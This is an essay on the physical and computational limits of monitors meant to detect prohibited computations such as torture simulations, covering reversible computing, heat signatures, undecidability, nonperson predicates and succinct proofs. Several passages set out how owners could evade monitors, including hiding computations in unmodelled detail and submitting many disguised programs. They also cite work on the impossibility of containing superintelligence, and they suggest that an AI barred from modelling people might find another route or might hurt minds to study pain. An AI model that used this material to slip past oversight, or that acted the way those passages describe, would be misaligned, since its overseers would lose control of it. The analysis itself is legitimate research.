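The monitor can clear its own working by running backwards, but not its observations, because they came from outside. To remove those by subtraction, it needs the original bits, and by then the watched computer has moved on to a later state. The bits will reappear if the computer retraces its steps, as Bennett's does after copying its answer. The monitor must then store the whole record until the computer reverses, and follow it back step by step. An uncooperative owner could refuse to run the computer backwards, and the monitor would then have to erase a full memory, dissipating kT ln 2 of energy per bit.

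The monitor could also regenerate the bits, because a deterministic computation always takes the same steps from the same program and input. But a monitor that can do this doesn't need the record, because it can copy the program and input and replay the computation instead. Replaying forwards and then backwards takes about two steps for each original step, so with equally efficient hardware the overhead is about 2, compared with 1,000 for recording and erasing every step. The monitor would still use two-thirds of all the energy, even before counting the work of judging what it saw. Lloyd (2002) said in *The Computational Universe* that an accurate step-by-step simulation needs at least as many bits and steps as the system it simulates, so an exact replay cannot be much smaller than the original computation. The monitor also cannot regenerate messages from outside or random noise, so it must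 store them indefinitely or erase them.

Reversing a computation takes a lot of memory. Bennett's 1973 method needs time proportional to the length of the computation, but it stores something for every step. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* identifies memory, not time, as the method's limitation, and studies how to save memory by keeping a few checkpoints and recomputing the steps between them. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* describes this as a game in which each checkpoint is a pebble on a line. The player may add or remove a pebble only if there is a pebble on the position just before it.

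According to *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, n checkpoints require memory proportional to n, but the number of steps grows roughly as 3^n once there are enough checkpoints to span the computation. A computation of a million steps needs about 20 checkpoints, and 3^20 is 3.5 billion. At a thousandth of kT ln 2 per step, these steps would dissipate as much energy as erasing 3.5 million bits. Erasing a one-bit record of each of the original million steps would dissipate less than a third as much. A reversible monitor therefore saves energy only if it has plenty of memory or can run very slowly.

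A monitor with enough memory can copy a computer's bits while they are available and analyse them later. Working slowly also saves energy, because, as Bennett, Hanson and Riedel note, the friction of each operation is inversely proportional to the time it takes. A monitor with ten times as many processors, each running at a tenth of the speed, would therefore do the same work with a tenth of the friction, but it would use much more matter. Without the extra processors, it would fall nine days further behind the computer every ten days, and so could do little to help a simulated person who is suffering now.

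The copying may also slow the watched computer. In the second part of *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) studied reversible computers that wander back and forth through their steps with only a slight tendency to move forward. Each computer progresses at a rate proportional to b, the probability of a forward move minus the probability of a backward one, but two computers that must reach a certain step together do so at a rate proportional to b². If one arrives early, it will probably wander away from the step again, because waiting there would be irreversible.

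With b at 0.001, each meeting takes about as long as 1,000 ordinary steps. Meeting a monitor every 1,000 steps would roughly halve the computer's speed, while meeting it every 100,000 steps would slow the computer by about 1%. Earley suggests letting only a few processors synchronise at a time and giving them more of the available energy. This would suit a monitor that takes occasional samples, but not one that watches every processor constantly.

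### Volume and surface

Processors and memory can fill a computer's volume, but energy, heat and signals have to cross its surface. In the first part of *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley shows that the sustained speed of a large ordinary computer can grow only in proportion to its surface area, A, because of the heat it produces. A reversible computer can reach a speed proportional to √(AV), where V is its volume. Its speed would grow in proportion to V only at absolute zero, which no machine can reach.

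If a reversible computer becomes 100 times wider, its volume grows by a factor of a million, its surface by 10,000 and its speed by 100,000, so there is ten times as much computation per square metre of surface. A monitor outside can therefore observe a smaller share of the computation as the computer grows, and must either take a sample or be moved inside. Ordinary computers have less of this problem because their speed grows in proportion to their surface.

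A monitor inside the computer can read more, but its heat must leave through the same surface as the computer's. Let f be the share of steps that it records and later erases, and let x be the computer's speed as a fraction of its speed without a monitor. If the unmonitored computer dissipates a thousandth of kT ln 2 per step, and friction per step is proportional to speed, a fixed limit on heat gives

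x² + 1000fx = 1.

Recording 1% of a computer's steps slows it to about 10% of its former speed. Recording 0.1% slows it to 62%, and recording 0.01% slows it to 95%.

Lloyd's limits for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer show how severe the bottleneck at the surface can be. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all its mass were available as energy, the computer could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 2 × 10^31 bits. This is an upper bound rather than a design, because the computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

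Lloyd's figures imply that radiation could carry about 7 × 10^40 bits per second out of such a computer, or one bit for every 7.5 billion operations. Sending out a single snapshot of its memory would take 0.3 nanoseconds, during which the computer would perform 7.5 billion operations per bit of memory. The computer would also need this outflow to remove errors, so if a monitor used some of it, the computer would have to slow down or make fewer errors. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a speed limit a thousand times lower for parallel computation, but even at that speed only one bit could leave for every 7.5 million operations.

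Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each nucleus, which could perform about 10^40 operations per second. That is enough to run 10^24 human minds at 10^16 operations per second each. As a one-litre cube at room temperature, cooled only by radiation, it could give off about 28 watts and 10^22 bits per second. An outside monitor would receive one bit about each mind every 100 seconds. If the monitor instead received 10^8 bits per second from each mind it followed, about the bandwidth of the human senses, it could follow 10^14 minds, or one in ten billion.

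More powerful transmitters would help little, because the highest possible data rate of a light or radio signal grows only as its power raised to three-quarters, as Lachmann, Newman and Moore calculate in *The Physical Limits of Communication*. Sending out one bit for every operation would require 10^24 times the cube's 28 watts, or about 7% of the Sun's output. If a monitor inside the cube recorded and erased one bit per operation, it would release at least 2.9 × 10^19 watts of heat, roughly 160 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

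These figures assume that the monitor knows which physical states represent data. A monitor that did not trust the owner to identify those states might try to track the matter itself. Garner and Vedral (2016), in *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility*, calculated the largest object that anyone could have tracked in full detail since the beginning of time using all the resources of the visible universe. Its radius is about ten microns, or 10^-19 metres if the tracker erases its records irreversibly. Their calculation assumes tracking down to the smallest meaningful units of length and time, and they note that coarser tracking would allow larger objects. A real monitor would have to use a coarse description, and an owner could try to hide a computation in the details it left out.

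### Measuring a quantum computation

Even a monitor with unlimited energy would have trouble with a quantum computer. Its bits, called qubits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and several qubits can be entangled, which means they share a state that can't be described one qubit at a time. Measuring a qubit gives either 0 or 1 and destroys the combination. The monitor can't make a copy to measure, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Bennett's method of copying with almost no energy therefore works only for ordinary bits.

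Some entanglement can survive frequent measurement. *Entanglement dynamics in hybrid quantum circuits* (2021) describes simulations of random circuits in which each qubit has some probability of being measured at every step. Entanglement spread through the whole system when this probability was below about 16%, but stayed short-range when it was higher. *Random Quantum Circuits* (2022) explains that such a transition can occur even if any qubit can interact with any other. *Experimental Realization of a Measurement-Induced Entanglement Phase Transition* (2022) reports one on a superconducting processor, where each measurement took about 750 nanoseconds.

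However, a monitor could not safely measure 15% of the qubits. Entanglement in a random circuit doesn't show that a useful algorithm would still give the right answer, and a single badly placed measurement can make the algorithm fail.

A less disruptive method is to make a measurement that leaves the data intact. Earley describes a computer that repeatedly checks whether it is still in a valid state, a check that lets the computation continue. A monitor could check for prohibited states in the same way if somebody could define them precisely enough. If the computation were in a superposition of permitted and prohibited states, the check would force it into one or the other.

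A monitor that knew the program and the starting state could also prepare a second run and measure that instead. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that the operators of a simulation could eavesdrop on quantum-encrypted messages inside it, even if the simulation's quantum properties were genuine. A Sysop that ran the physical layer might have a similar advantage over its citizens, but an inspector who arrived halfway through a computation without knowing how it began would not.

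### Waste heat

Heat is the one sign of computation that an owner cannot entirely suppress. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, analysed computers that surround a star and capture its light. They cannot store the energy for long without destroying themselves, so their infrared glow reveals how much they use. If they operate at the Landauer limit, the number of operations per second is

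(4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

where L is the star's power output, T is the temperature of the computers' outer surface and T* is the temperature of the star's surface. The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries away more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a body at that temperature. For the Sun and computers at 300 kelvin, the formula gives 1.7 × 10^47 operations per second.

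An outside observer would not know how efficient the computers were. If they were as wasteful as today's, the true amount of computation would be 10^8 times lower than an estimate that assumes the Landauer limit. If they dissipated a thousandth of that limit per step, it would be 1,000 times higher. The same glow could therefore come from amounts of computation that differ by eleven orders of magnitude, and the observer could narrow this range only by learning something about the hardware.

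Bradbury's brown dwarf would be harder to spot than a new source of heat because it already glows in the infrared. If his computers ran on that energy, they would shift the brown dwarf's spectrum to a lower temperature without changing its total output. Wright notes that dust around ordinary stars can also produce excess infrared, so a monitor would need other evidence to conclude that anyone was computing there.

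The heat would not reveal what the computers were running. In principle the erased bits survive in it, but scattered among the motions of countless molecules. Intercepting signals might not help either. Lachmann, Newman and Moore show that, to anyone who doesn't know the code, the most efficient possible message looks exactly like black-body radiation, the glow of an ideal warm object. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) objects that a perfect black-body spectrum would be conspicuous, because almost no natural object emits one. It adds that practical senders would skip the frequencies that interstellar matter absorbs, leaving sharp edges in the spectrum. Those edges could lead a monitor to Bradbury's computers, but the monitor would have to examine the computers from inside to learn whether anyone was suffering in them.

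## Deciding whether a computation is a prohibited one

A monitor that can read everything in Bradbury's computers still has to decide whether a computation is prohibited. Having the complete program isn't always enough, because there is no general method for working out what a program will do.

### Undecidable threats

Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem has no general solution starts from the assumption that some program, H, can always predict whether any program will stop on a given input. One could then write a program, D, that takes a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D must be wrong.

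Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can measure.

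*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to harmful machines. The proof takes any program T and constructs a new program that runs T and then harms people. The new program does harm only if T stops, so a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem. The proof assumes that running T is harmless because T is isolated from the world. That assumption fails when the harm is simulated suffering, because T might itself contain a tortured mind. Rice's theorem doesn't quite fit this case either, since two programs can give identical outputs even if only one of them simulates a mind.

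*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) contains a construction that can be adapted to produce a program the monitor's test will misjudge. The program runs the test on its own text. It stops if the verdict is "prohibited" and starts a simulation of torture if the verdict is "allowed", so the test is wrong either way. The argument assumes only that running the test is not itself a prohibited computation, and nobody would want a monitor that ran a prohibited computation each time it checked a program.

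In his 2001 message about enlightened despots, Sandberg thought that there were probably "undecidable threats", which no finite amount of computation could show to be either dangerous or safe. A civilisation that wanted guaranteed safety would fall into a "Gödel-like trap". It would have to confine itself to a finite range of possibilities, or the Sysop would have to let undecidable risks through. Atkins asked for an example and argued that the Sysop could simulate anything to find out what it does, unless the thing was "bigger" than the Sysop.

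Simulation doesn't answer Sandberg's point as he put it, because the Sysop could watch a simulated program do nothing wrong for a trillion steps and still not know what it will do next. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that a particular program can still be judged correctly, even though Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. The Sysop might therefore find a proof that a given program is harmless. But such a proof may not exist, even if the program is harmless. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) infers from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about safety unprovable.

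However, a computer with a finite supply of energy can perform only a finite number of steps. Running a program for a trillion steps shows what it does in those steps. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only six internal states that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops. No physical computer could run that long, so a monitor would need to know only what the machine does before the energy runs out.

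Atkins is therefore right about any finite run, provided that the monitor has the program and its inputs and can recognise a prohibited state. Sandberg is right about guarantees with no time limit, such as a certificate that an AI will never become dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe program that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next revision. A monitor doesn't need this answer in advance if it keeps checking for as long as the program runs, because a revision is just another step in the run.

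A monitor needs only roughly 600 bits of memory to check whether a sealed computer with 300 bits will ever halt. The computer has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The monitor can therefore simulate it and count the steps. Melo and colleagues overstate the memory needed when they say that checking a finite computer requires a much bigger one, which requires a bigger one still. The obstacle is time, since even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would take about 10^32 years to count 2 × 10^90 steps.

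### When there is no shortcut

For finite runs, then, the obstacle is computing resources rather than undecidability. A monitor that replayed every run would use half of all computing resources. To use much less, it would have to predict what programs do without carrying out all their steps.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, limits how far this can go. It shows that a computer with more time can solve problems it could not solve with less. In its standard form, for almost any natural time limit f(n) on an input of length n, some problem can be solved in time proportional to f(n) log f(n) but not in any time that grows more slowly than f(n).

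The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. Suppose a test predicts what any program will do in its first million steps and never takes more than 900,000 steps. An owner could write a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. If this adds 1,000 steps, the program will contradict the prediction by step 901,000, which is within the million steps the prediction covers. A test that is right about every program must therefore take nearly as long as the run itself in some cases, so it cannot always achieve an examination ratio of 0.01. Faster hardware would finish the test sooner but would still need about as many steps.

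This limit applies to the worst case, and some programs are easy to predict without running them, such as one that adds 1 to a counter a trillion times. A monitor can have a low examination ratio if it accepts some wrong verdicts, if the civilisation restricts which programs may run, or if owners supply proofs about their programs. A test that uses random numbers and occasionally errs might also escape the limit, since nobody has proved an equally general theorem for such tests, although no general shortcut of this kind is known.

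### Replay that repeats the offence

If a program contains a suffering mind, replaying the program makes that mind suffer again, which is a worse drawback than the resources replay uses. Alfonseca and colleagues say that a test for harm must simulate the program in isolation so that the test harms nobody, but isolation protects only those outside the simulation.

Suppose that a monitor replays a random share s of computations after they have finished. Each replay of a torture simulation adds as much suffering as the original. If the threat of being caught deters a share d of the torture, the total becomes (1 − d)(1 + s) times what it would have been without a monitor. The monitor reduces suffering only if

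d > s / (1 + s).

Replaying a computation that contains torture repeats the torture, so a monitor that replays every computation must deter at least half of all torture to avoid increasing the total. A monitor that replays 1% of computations must deter only about 1%, which seems much easier if the penalty is severe.

The monitor could instead run each program itself before allowing the owner to run it, and stop at the first sign of suffering. If it can recognise torture after one simulated hour, a program that would have inflicted a thousand hours of torture inflicts only one. But the monitor would itself cause that hour of torture, and testing would delay every program.

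Some people may doubt that repeating a computation exactly adds any suffering. A commenter on *Computation Hazards* asked whether running a simulation a thousand times makes it count a thousand times as much, and whether copying its data to a thousand disks would do the same. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, considers a universe containing a computer that simulates that universe, including everyone in it. He argues that it would be meaningless to ask which version of a person is real and which is "just a copy". His argument is a reason not to dismiss the mind in a replay as a mere copy, but it doesn't settle whether two identical experiences are worse than one.

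If repeating a computation adds no suffering, replaying a program after it has run is harmless. Running the whole program beforehand to check it would be pointless, because the monitor would create all the suffering that the ban could have prevented. On Bostrom's view that a simulation is a physical event like any other, two runs are two events, and it is natural to count both.

A less detailed replay might not create a mind, but it would be hard to be sure. Yudkowsky argued that a model full of abstractions may still be sentient as a whole interacting system, because an element labelled "abstract" is still part of the computation. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output of an AI model and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless substitute, which avoids the need to examine the inside of the model. This does not protect a victim whose suffering never appears in the output.

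### Nonperson predicates

Yudkowsky proposed a test called a nonperson predicate, which returns 1 for every program that is a person and either 0 or 1 for any other program. A result of 0 means that the program is not a person, while a result of 1 leaves the question open. A monitor can use several such tests and allow a program as soon as any of them returns 0.

The program that contradicts its own test does not defeat a nonperson predicate. If the predicate returns 1, the monitor blocks the program, even though that result would have made it stop without hurting anyone. The only mistake is blocking a harmless program, which the definition of a nonperson predicate permits.

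Simple predicates are easy to find, but useful ones are much harder. *Computation Hazards* says that squaring the numbers from 1 to 100 will not simulate anybody, and that a program that soon starts repeating itself is unlikely to be a person. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article about minds that suffer inside other computations, points out that a predicate could satisfy the definition by clearing only the empty program. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial predicates. An AI that has to deal with people needs a predicate that also clears good models of human behaviour, and these are the programs most likely to contain a person.

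No predicate can clear a whole class of programs if that class can carry out any computation. Arbital gives the example of a simulation of bodies moving under gravity, which looks harmless, although an enormous system of such bodies could in principle encode a computer that runs a person. Minds could also arise by accident in programs that have nothing to do with people. Arbital suggests that the most efficient program for allocating a computer's memory might turn out to be a conscious agent. This is speculative, but it means that a monitor can't clear a program based on its purpose alone.

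Bogdan Butnaru noticed that a test might itself create a person, even when the program it examines is harmless. Using the test to check itself doesn't help, because that check is another computation that would need checking first. One possible solution is to study the test once instead of before every use. A test that reads how much memory a program has and finishes within a thousand steps is very unlikely to contain a person, whatever the program is. A test that analyses how a program thinks would be far more useful, but it would be much harder to show that running it doesn't create a person.

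A real test would probably make both kinds of error. It would refuse some share of harmless programs (the false alarm rate) and allow some share of prohibited ones (the miss rate). Suppose owners submit a trillion programs of equal size, a million of which are prohibited. The rates below are illustrative.

| False alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmless programs refused | Prohibited programs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
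| 1% | 0 | 10 billion | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 100 million | 10,000 |

Suppose one program in a million is prohibited, and a test catches every prohibited program but also refuses 1% of harmless ones. Only about one in 10,000 of the refused programs would be prohibited, because harmless programs are so much more common. For half the refusals to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

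A test with a 0.01% false-alarm rate and a 1% miss rate would allow 9.9 billion more harmless programs and 9,000 more prohibited ones than a test with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 0.1% miss rate. As before, k is the harm a prohibited program does divided by the good a harmless one does. The more lenient test is better if k is below about 1.1 million. That would probably justify leniency towards brief or mild suffering, but someone who thinks extreme torture is incomparably worse than ordinary life is good would prefer the stricter test.

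A monitor could also examine the refused programs more closely. If the quick test has an examination ratio of 0.001 and the closer one a ratio of 1, the total overhead with a 1% false alarm rate is about 0.011. The closer examination could not fully replay the programs, because that would run the million prohibited ones that the quick test had caught.

These calculations assume that the error rates are known. Measuring them requires a set of correctly classified programs, which nobody can produce without settling which programs are conscious. Owners may also look for weaknesses in a test. If it misses 0.1% of disguised torture simulations at random, someone who can submit about 700 different disguises has an even chance of getting one through. Arbital predicts a similar problem even without malice, because an AI barred from modelling people in the obvious way will look for the next best way,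 which may encode a person in a form that nobody anticipated.

A nonperson predicate is also the wrong test for a civilisation whose citizens are software. Yudkowsky wanted to stop an AI from creating people by accident, so it made sense to exclude everything that might be a person. If half of a civilisation's computation is used to run its citizens, a monitor that blocked everything that might be a person would block at least half of that civilisation's computation. Forethought remarks that, from space, computers running copies of a person would probably look about the same as computers running hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A monitor that found either would have to determine what the minds felt, as well as whether they existed.

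### What a physical system computes

All these tests start with a program, but a monitor that inspects a machine observes only a physical object. It must work out which program the machine is running, and some philosophers have argued that this question has no definite answer.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that a rock can be described as running any program that takes no inputs. One such program might pass through the states A, B, A and C. A rock's atoms are always shifting slightly, so its physical states over four successive seconds are all different and can be numbered 1 to 4. If 1 and 3 stand for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, the rock has passed through the program's states in the right order. The same method works for any other such program. John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar,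 because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

If a match of this kind is enough to run a program, every rock is running every possible torture simulation. A ban on such simulations would then forbid all matter, or would forbid nothing in practice if nobody could obey it. A commenter on *Computation Hazards* similarly asked whether our computers matter much when every arrangement of atoms is already some kind of computation.

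Putnam and Searle concluded instead that running a program cannot be what gives something a mind. Searle believed that consciousness depends on the causal powers of brains, so simulating suffering would not produce suffering, just as simulating a storm would not make anything wet. If he is right, a monitor should look for hardware with the right causal powers and can ignore what the program represents.

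In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers defended the view that some systems run a given program and others don't. A program specifies what would happen from any of its states, including those it never enters in a given run, but Putnam's matching covers only what the rock actually did. Chalmers found that requiring a system to behave correctly from every state was still too weak, because a system with a reliable clock and a dial that can hold different settings could meet that requirement for any program without inputs. He therefore also required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the physical parts affecting one another as the program specifies. A program with 100 bits of memory needs 100 such parts that behave correctly from any of about 10^30 combinations, which a rock is extremely unlikely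 to have by chance.

Chalmers's answer gives the monitor something definite to look for, although it may be hard to find. Suppose a machine has ten components that each store one bit of a ten-bit program. Any component could hold any of the bits, and either of its physical states could stand for 1, so there are about 3.7 billion ways to read the machine. An owner who wants to use the results must know the right one and could be made to disclose it. But a torture simulation can run without anyone reading the results, so its owner could destroy every record of how to read the machine.

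Requiring separate parts may also cause a monitor to miss some minds. Error-correcting memories and some encrypted computers spread each bit over many components and use the same components for many bits. On a strict reading of Chalmers's condition, a mind running on such a machine might not count as running. It would be odd if adding protection against errors could make a person unconscious, so a monitor would do better to use a looser definition. But the looser the definition, the more accidental patterns in ordinary matter will satisfy it.

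### What counts as suffering

Even a monitor that could identify exactly which program was running would need a definition of suffering. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that personhood was a matter of degree, and said that he cared less about a dog than about a human and even less about a fly. Another thought that pleasure might matter instead of personhood. A nonperson predicate could correctly classify a simulated dog in agony as a nonperson and clear the simulation to run. A rule against suffering would need a different test, and people might set its threshold anywhere between flies and humans.

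A recent plan for settling space leaves the definition to later work. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The scenario ends with people dividing up space under rules that include bans on slavery and torture. A commenter on the group's announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, noted that the scenario's supplement on space governance treats the precise limits of these bans as a hard problem that may need reflection by advanced AI. The supplement's open questions include "What exactly are negatively-valenced experiences?" and whether such an experience might be excusable if a strongly positive life requires it. The second question recalls Bradbury's claim that simulated people need the chance to suffer.

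Another commenter objected that laws against slavery and torture were neither sufficient nor particularly well defined. One of the scenario's authors replied to the first commenter that the AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of these problems, and that using them for this was basically the right approach. The author agreed that making AIs this competent could be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. The scenario relies on many people spending years working with AIs of about human level before anything more powerful exists.

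Leaving the definition to an AI is reasonable if the alternative is to fix it now, when philosophers disagree about which systems are conscious at all. But the AI might run the computations the definition is meant to prohibit, for example by building minds and hurting them to study pain. When a commenter suggested leaving the question to a friendly AI, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. People could reduce the risk by having the AI start with evidence from existing humans and animals, though it might not learn much from this evidence about very different minds.

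A monitor installed before the work is finished will need a provisional definition. Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that is too narrow would leave loopholes. It suggests delaying the launch of probes until people have reflected enough to choose the nightwatchman's rules, and letting legitimate authorities update those rules afterwards. For suffering, a broad definition is safer to start with, because people can lift a mistaken ban later but cannot undo torture that a narrow definition allowed.

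## Checking a computation without repeating it

A civilisation with even a provisional definition of suffering still has to apply it to a great many computations. If an owner who has already run a program hands over the result with evidence that it is right, checking the evidence may take much less work than the run did. Sandberg and Leitl both assumed that a monitor would need roughly as much capacity as the society it watched, or more. The time hierarchy theorem seems to support them, but only for a monitor that works without such evidence, because no test working alone can predict what every program will do in far fewer steps than the program takes.

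### Freivalds's check

A simple example is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, because the product has n² entries and each entry takes n multiplications. *Maverick* (2026) explains that a method the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 can check the product in only about n² steps.

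Suppose an owner claims that C is the product of A and B, all n × n matrices. The monitor picks a random column r of n zeros and ones and computes A(Br) and Cr. This takes three matrix-by-column multiplications, or 3n² steps. If the claim is true, the two results always match.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the owner claims that it is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If r is (0, 1), the monitor gets (22, 50) from A(Br) and (22, 51) from Cr, and so finds the error. It also finds the error if r is (1, 1), but not if r is (1, 0) or (0, 0). The monitor therefore has a one-half chance of missing the error.

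The chance that a wrong C passes the check is at most one half, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) briefly explains why. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in row j and column k. Changing only the kth number in r from 0 to 1 then changes the jth number in Dr, so at most one of the two choices can make that number zero, which it must be for C to pass. Each repetition with a new random r halves the maximum chance of error.

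For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes 10^12 multiplications. Twenty rounds of the check take 6 × 10^9 and miss a wrong answer less than one time in a million. The examination ratio is 0.006, and it falls as the matrices grow. The ratio is higher if the matrices are multiplied by a faster method. The monitor can also do the arithmetic in a finite number system and draw the entries of r from all its values instead of only 0 and 1. With a billion possible values, a single round misses a wrong answer at most one time in a billion.

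*Maverick* also notes that the check saves no work when the owner has multiplied a matrix by a single column, because the multiplication and the check each take about n² steps. Products of this kind make up much of the computation when a language model writes one word at a time for one user. The monitor must also be able to read all three matrices, which an owner may want to keep secret.

### Proofs that a small computer can check

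Freivalds's method works for only one kind of calculation. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) showed that an owner can make any computation quick to check by recording it in a special form.

The owner first lists every access to memory, with its time and the time of the previous access to the same place. A false entry will then contradict another one, for example by recording a read of 7 where the program last wrote a 5. The owner turns this list into a colouring of a large network, and the list is valid if every pair of neighbours in the network has a permitted pair of colours.

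A monitor that looked at a few random pairs would still almost certainly miss one bad pair among a trillion. The owner therefore has to encode the colouring using polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so across a million points their values differ at 99.9% or more. The 1991 proof uses polynomials in several variables, which follow a similar rule. A single false step therefore causes errors almost everywhere in the record, and the monitor can detect them by reading a few places at random.

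If the original computation took t steps, preparing the record takes about t^(1+ε) steps, where ε is a positive number that the owner and monitor can choose. The number of steps needed for checking is proportional to a power of log t, with an exponent proportional to 1/ε. Suppose the exponent is exactly 1/ε and t is 10^30, so log t is about 100 in base 2. If ε is 0.1, the owner does a thousand times the original work and the monitor does 10^20 steps, a ten-billionth of the original. If ε is 0.5, the monitor needs only 10,000 steps, but the owner must do 10^15 times the original work.

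Babai and colleagues wrote that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". This works even if the supercomputers are faulty or run dishonest software, because the PC will reject a record that doesn't fit the rules. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, and the same checker works for every problem, so engineers can study it once and build it into hardware. This greatly weakens Sandberg's worry about monitors that need monitoring. The checker is also very unlikely to create or replay a mind, since it does only a little arithmetic on a few numbers from the record.

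One condition is that the program and its input are written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise an owner could change one digit of the input and supply a valid proof about the wrong computation, and the checker would probably never look at that digit.

Later researchers made the proofs more practical. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed an exchange of questions and answers in which the checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali showed how to shrink the proof. The owner computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record, which commits the owner to its contents, and then reveals only the parts the checker asks to see. Cryptographers call the result a succinct proof.

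Shrinking the proof makes it possible for an owner with enough computing power to forge one. Designers usually aim for 128 bits of security, which means that a forger would need about 2^128 attempts. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter, at 10^40 operations per second, could make that many in about 0.03 seconds if each attempt took one operation. With 256 bits, it would need about 4 × 10^29 years. A civilisation with computronium could therefore still use succinct proofs, but it would need a higher security level than is usual today.

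### Costs in 2025 and 2026

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, runs ordinary software and produces a succinct proof that the software ran correctly. A 2017 talk from the Pepper Project estimated that producing a proof took about ten million times as much work as the computation itself. Justin Thaler's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, published by a16z crypto, put the figure for zkVMs at close to a million times, and suggested that mainstream use probably required 10,000 times or less. *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, a later a16z crypto article by the developers of a zkVM called Jolt, including Thaler, reported that they had reduced the figure to below 100,000 times, with proofs of about 50 kilobytes.

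The most demanding trials concern Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by many computers called validators. A new block of transactions appears every 12 seconds, and each validator re-runs it. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*, Gold (2025) proposed letting validators check proofs instead. She wanted a proof of at most 300 kilobytes within 10 seconds, from hardware that used no more than 10 kilowatts and cost up to $100,000.

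The field reached that speed quickly. According to *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), by December 2025 the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost had fallen 45-fold. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the developers of OpenVM used only four graphics cards to prove a block in 5.0 seconds on average and 99% of blocks within 9.7 seconds. Validators were still re-running blocks, however. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* described an October 2026 trial that had produced more than 36,000 proofs on a test network, where validators still ran the transactions themselves.

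A proof system's speed is easier to measure than its security. Kadianakis warned that mathematicians had disproved some of the conjectures behind popular proof systems, so a system advertised with 100 bits of security might have only 80. That would make a forgery about a million times easier. Thaler also thought zkVMs were full of bugs, and a bug in the checker could let an owner prove something false without making 2^80 attempts.

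Proofs are small and quick to check when the computation is large. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026) found in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* that some systems produce proofs of less than a kilobyte, although no type of system was best on every measure. Checking a proof saves much less time when the computation is small. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes a carbon accounting process of 30 activities. In one configuration, running the process without a proof took 1.90 seconds and checking its proof took 0.73 seconds, an examination ratio of about 0.4.

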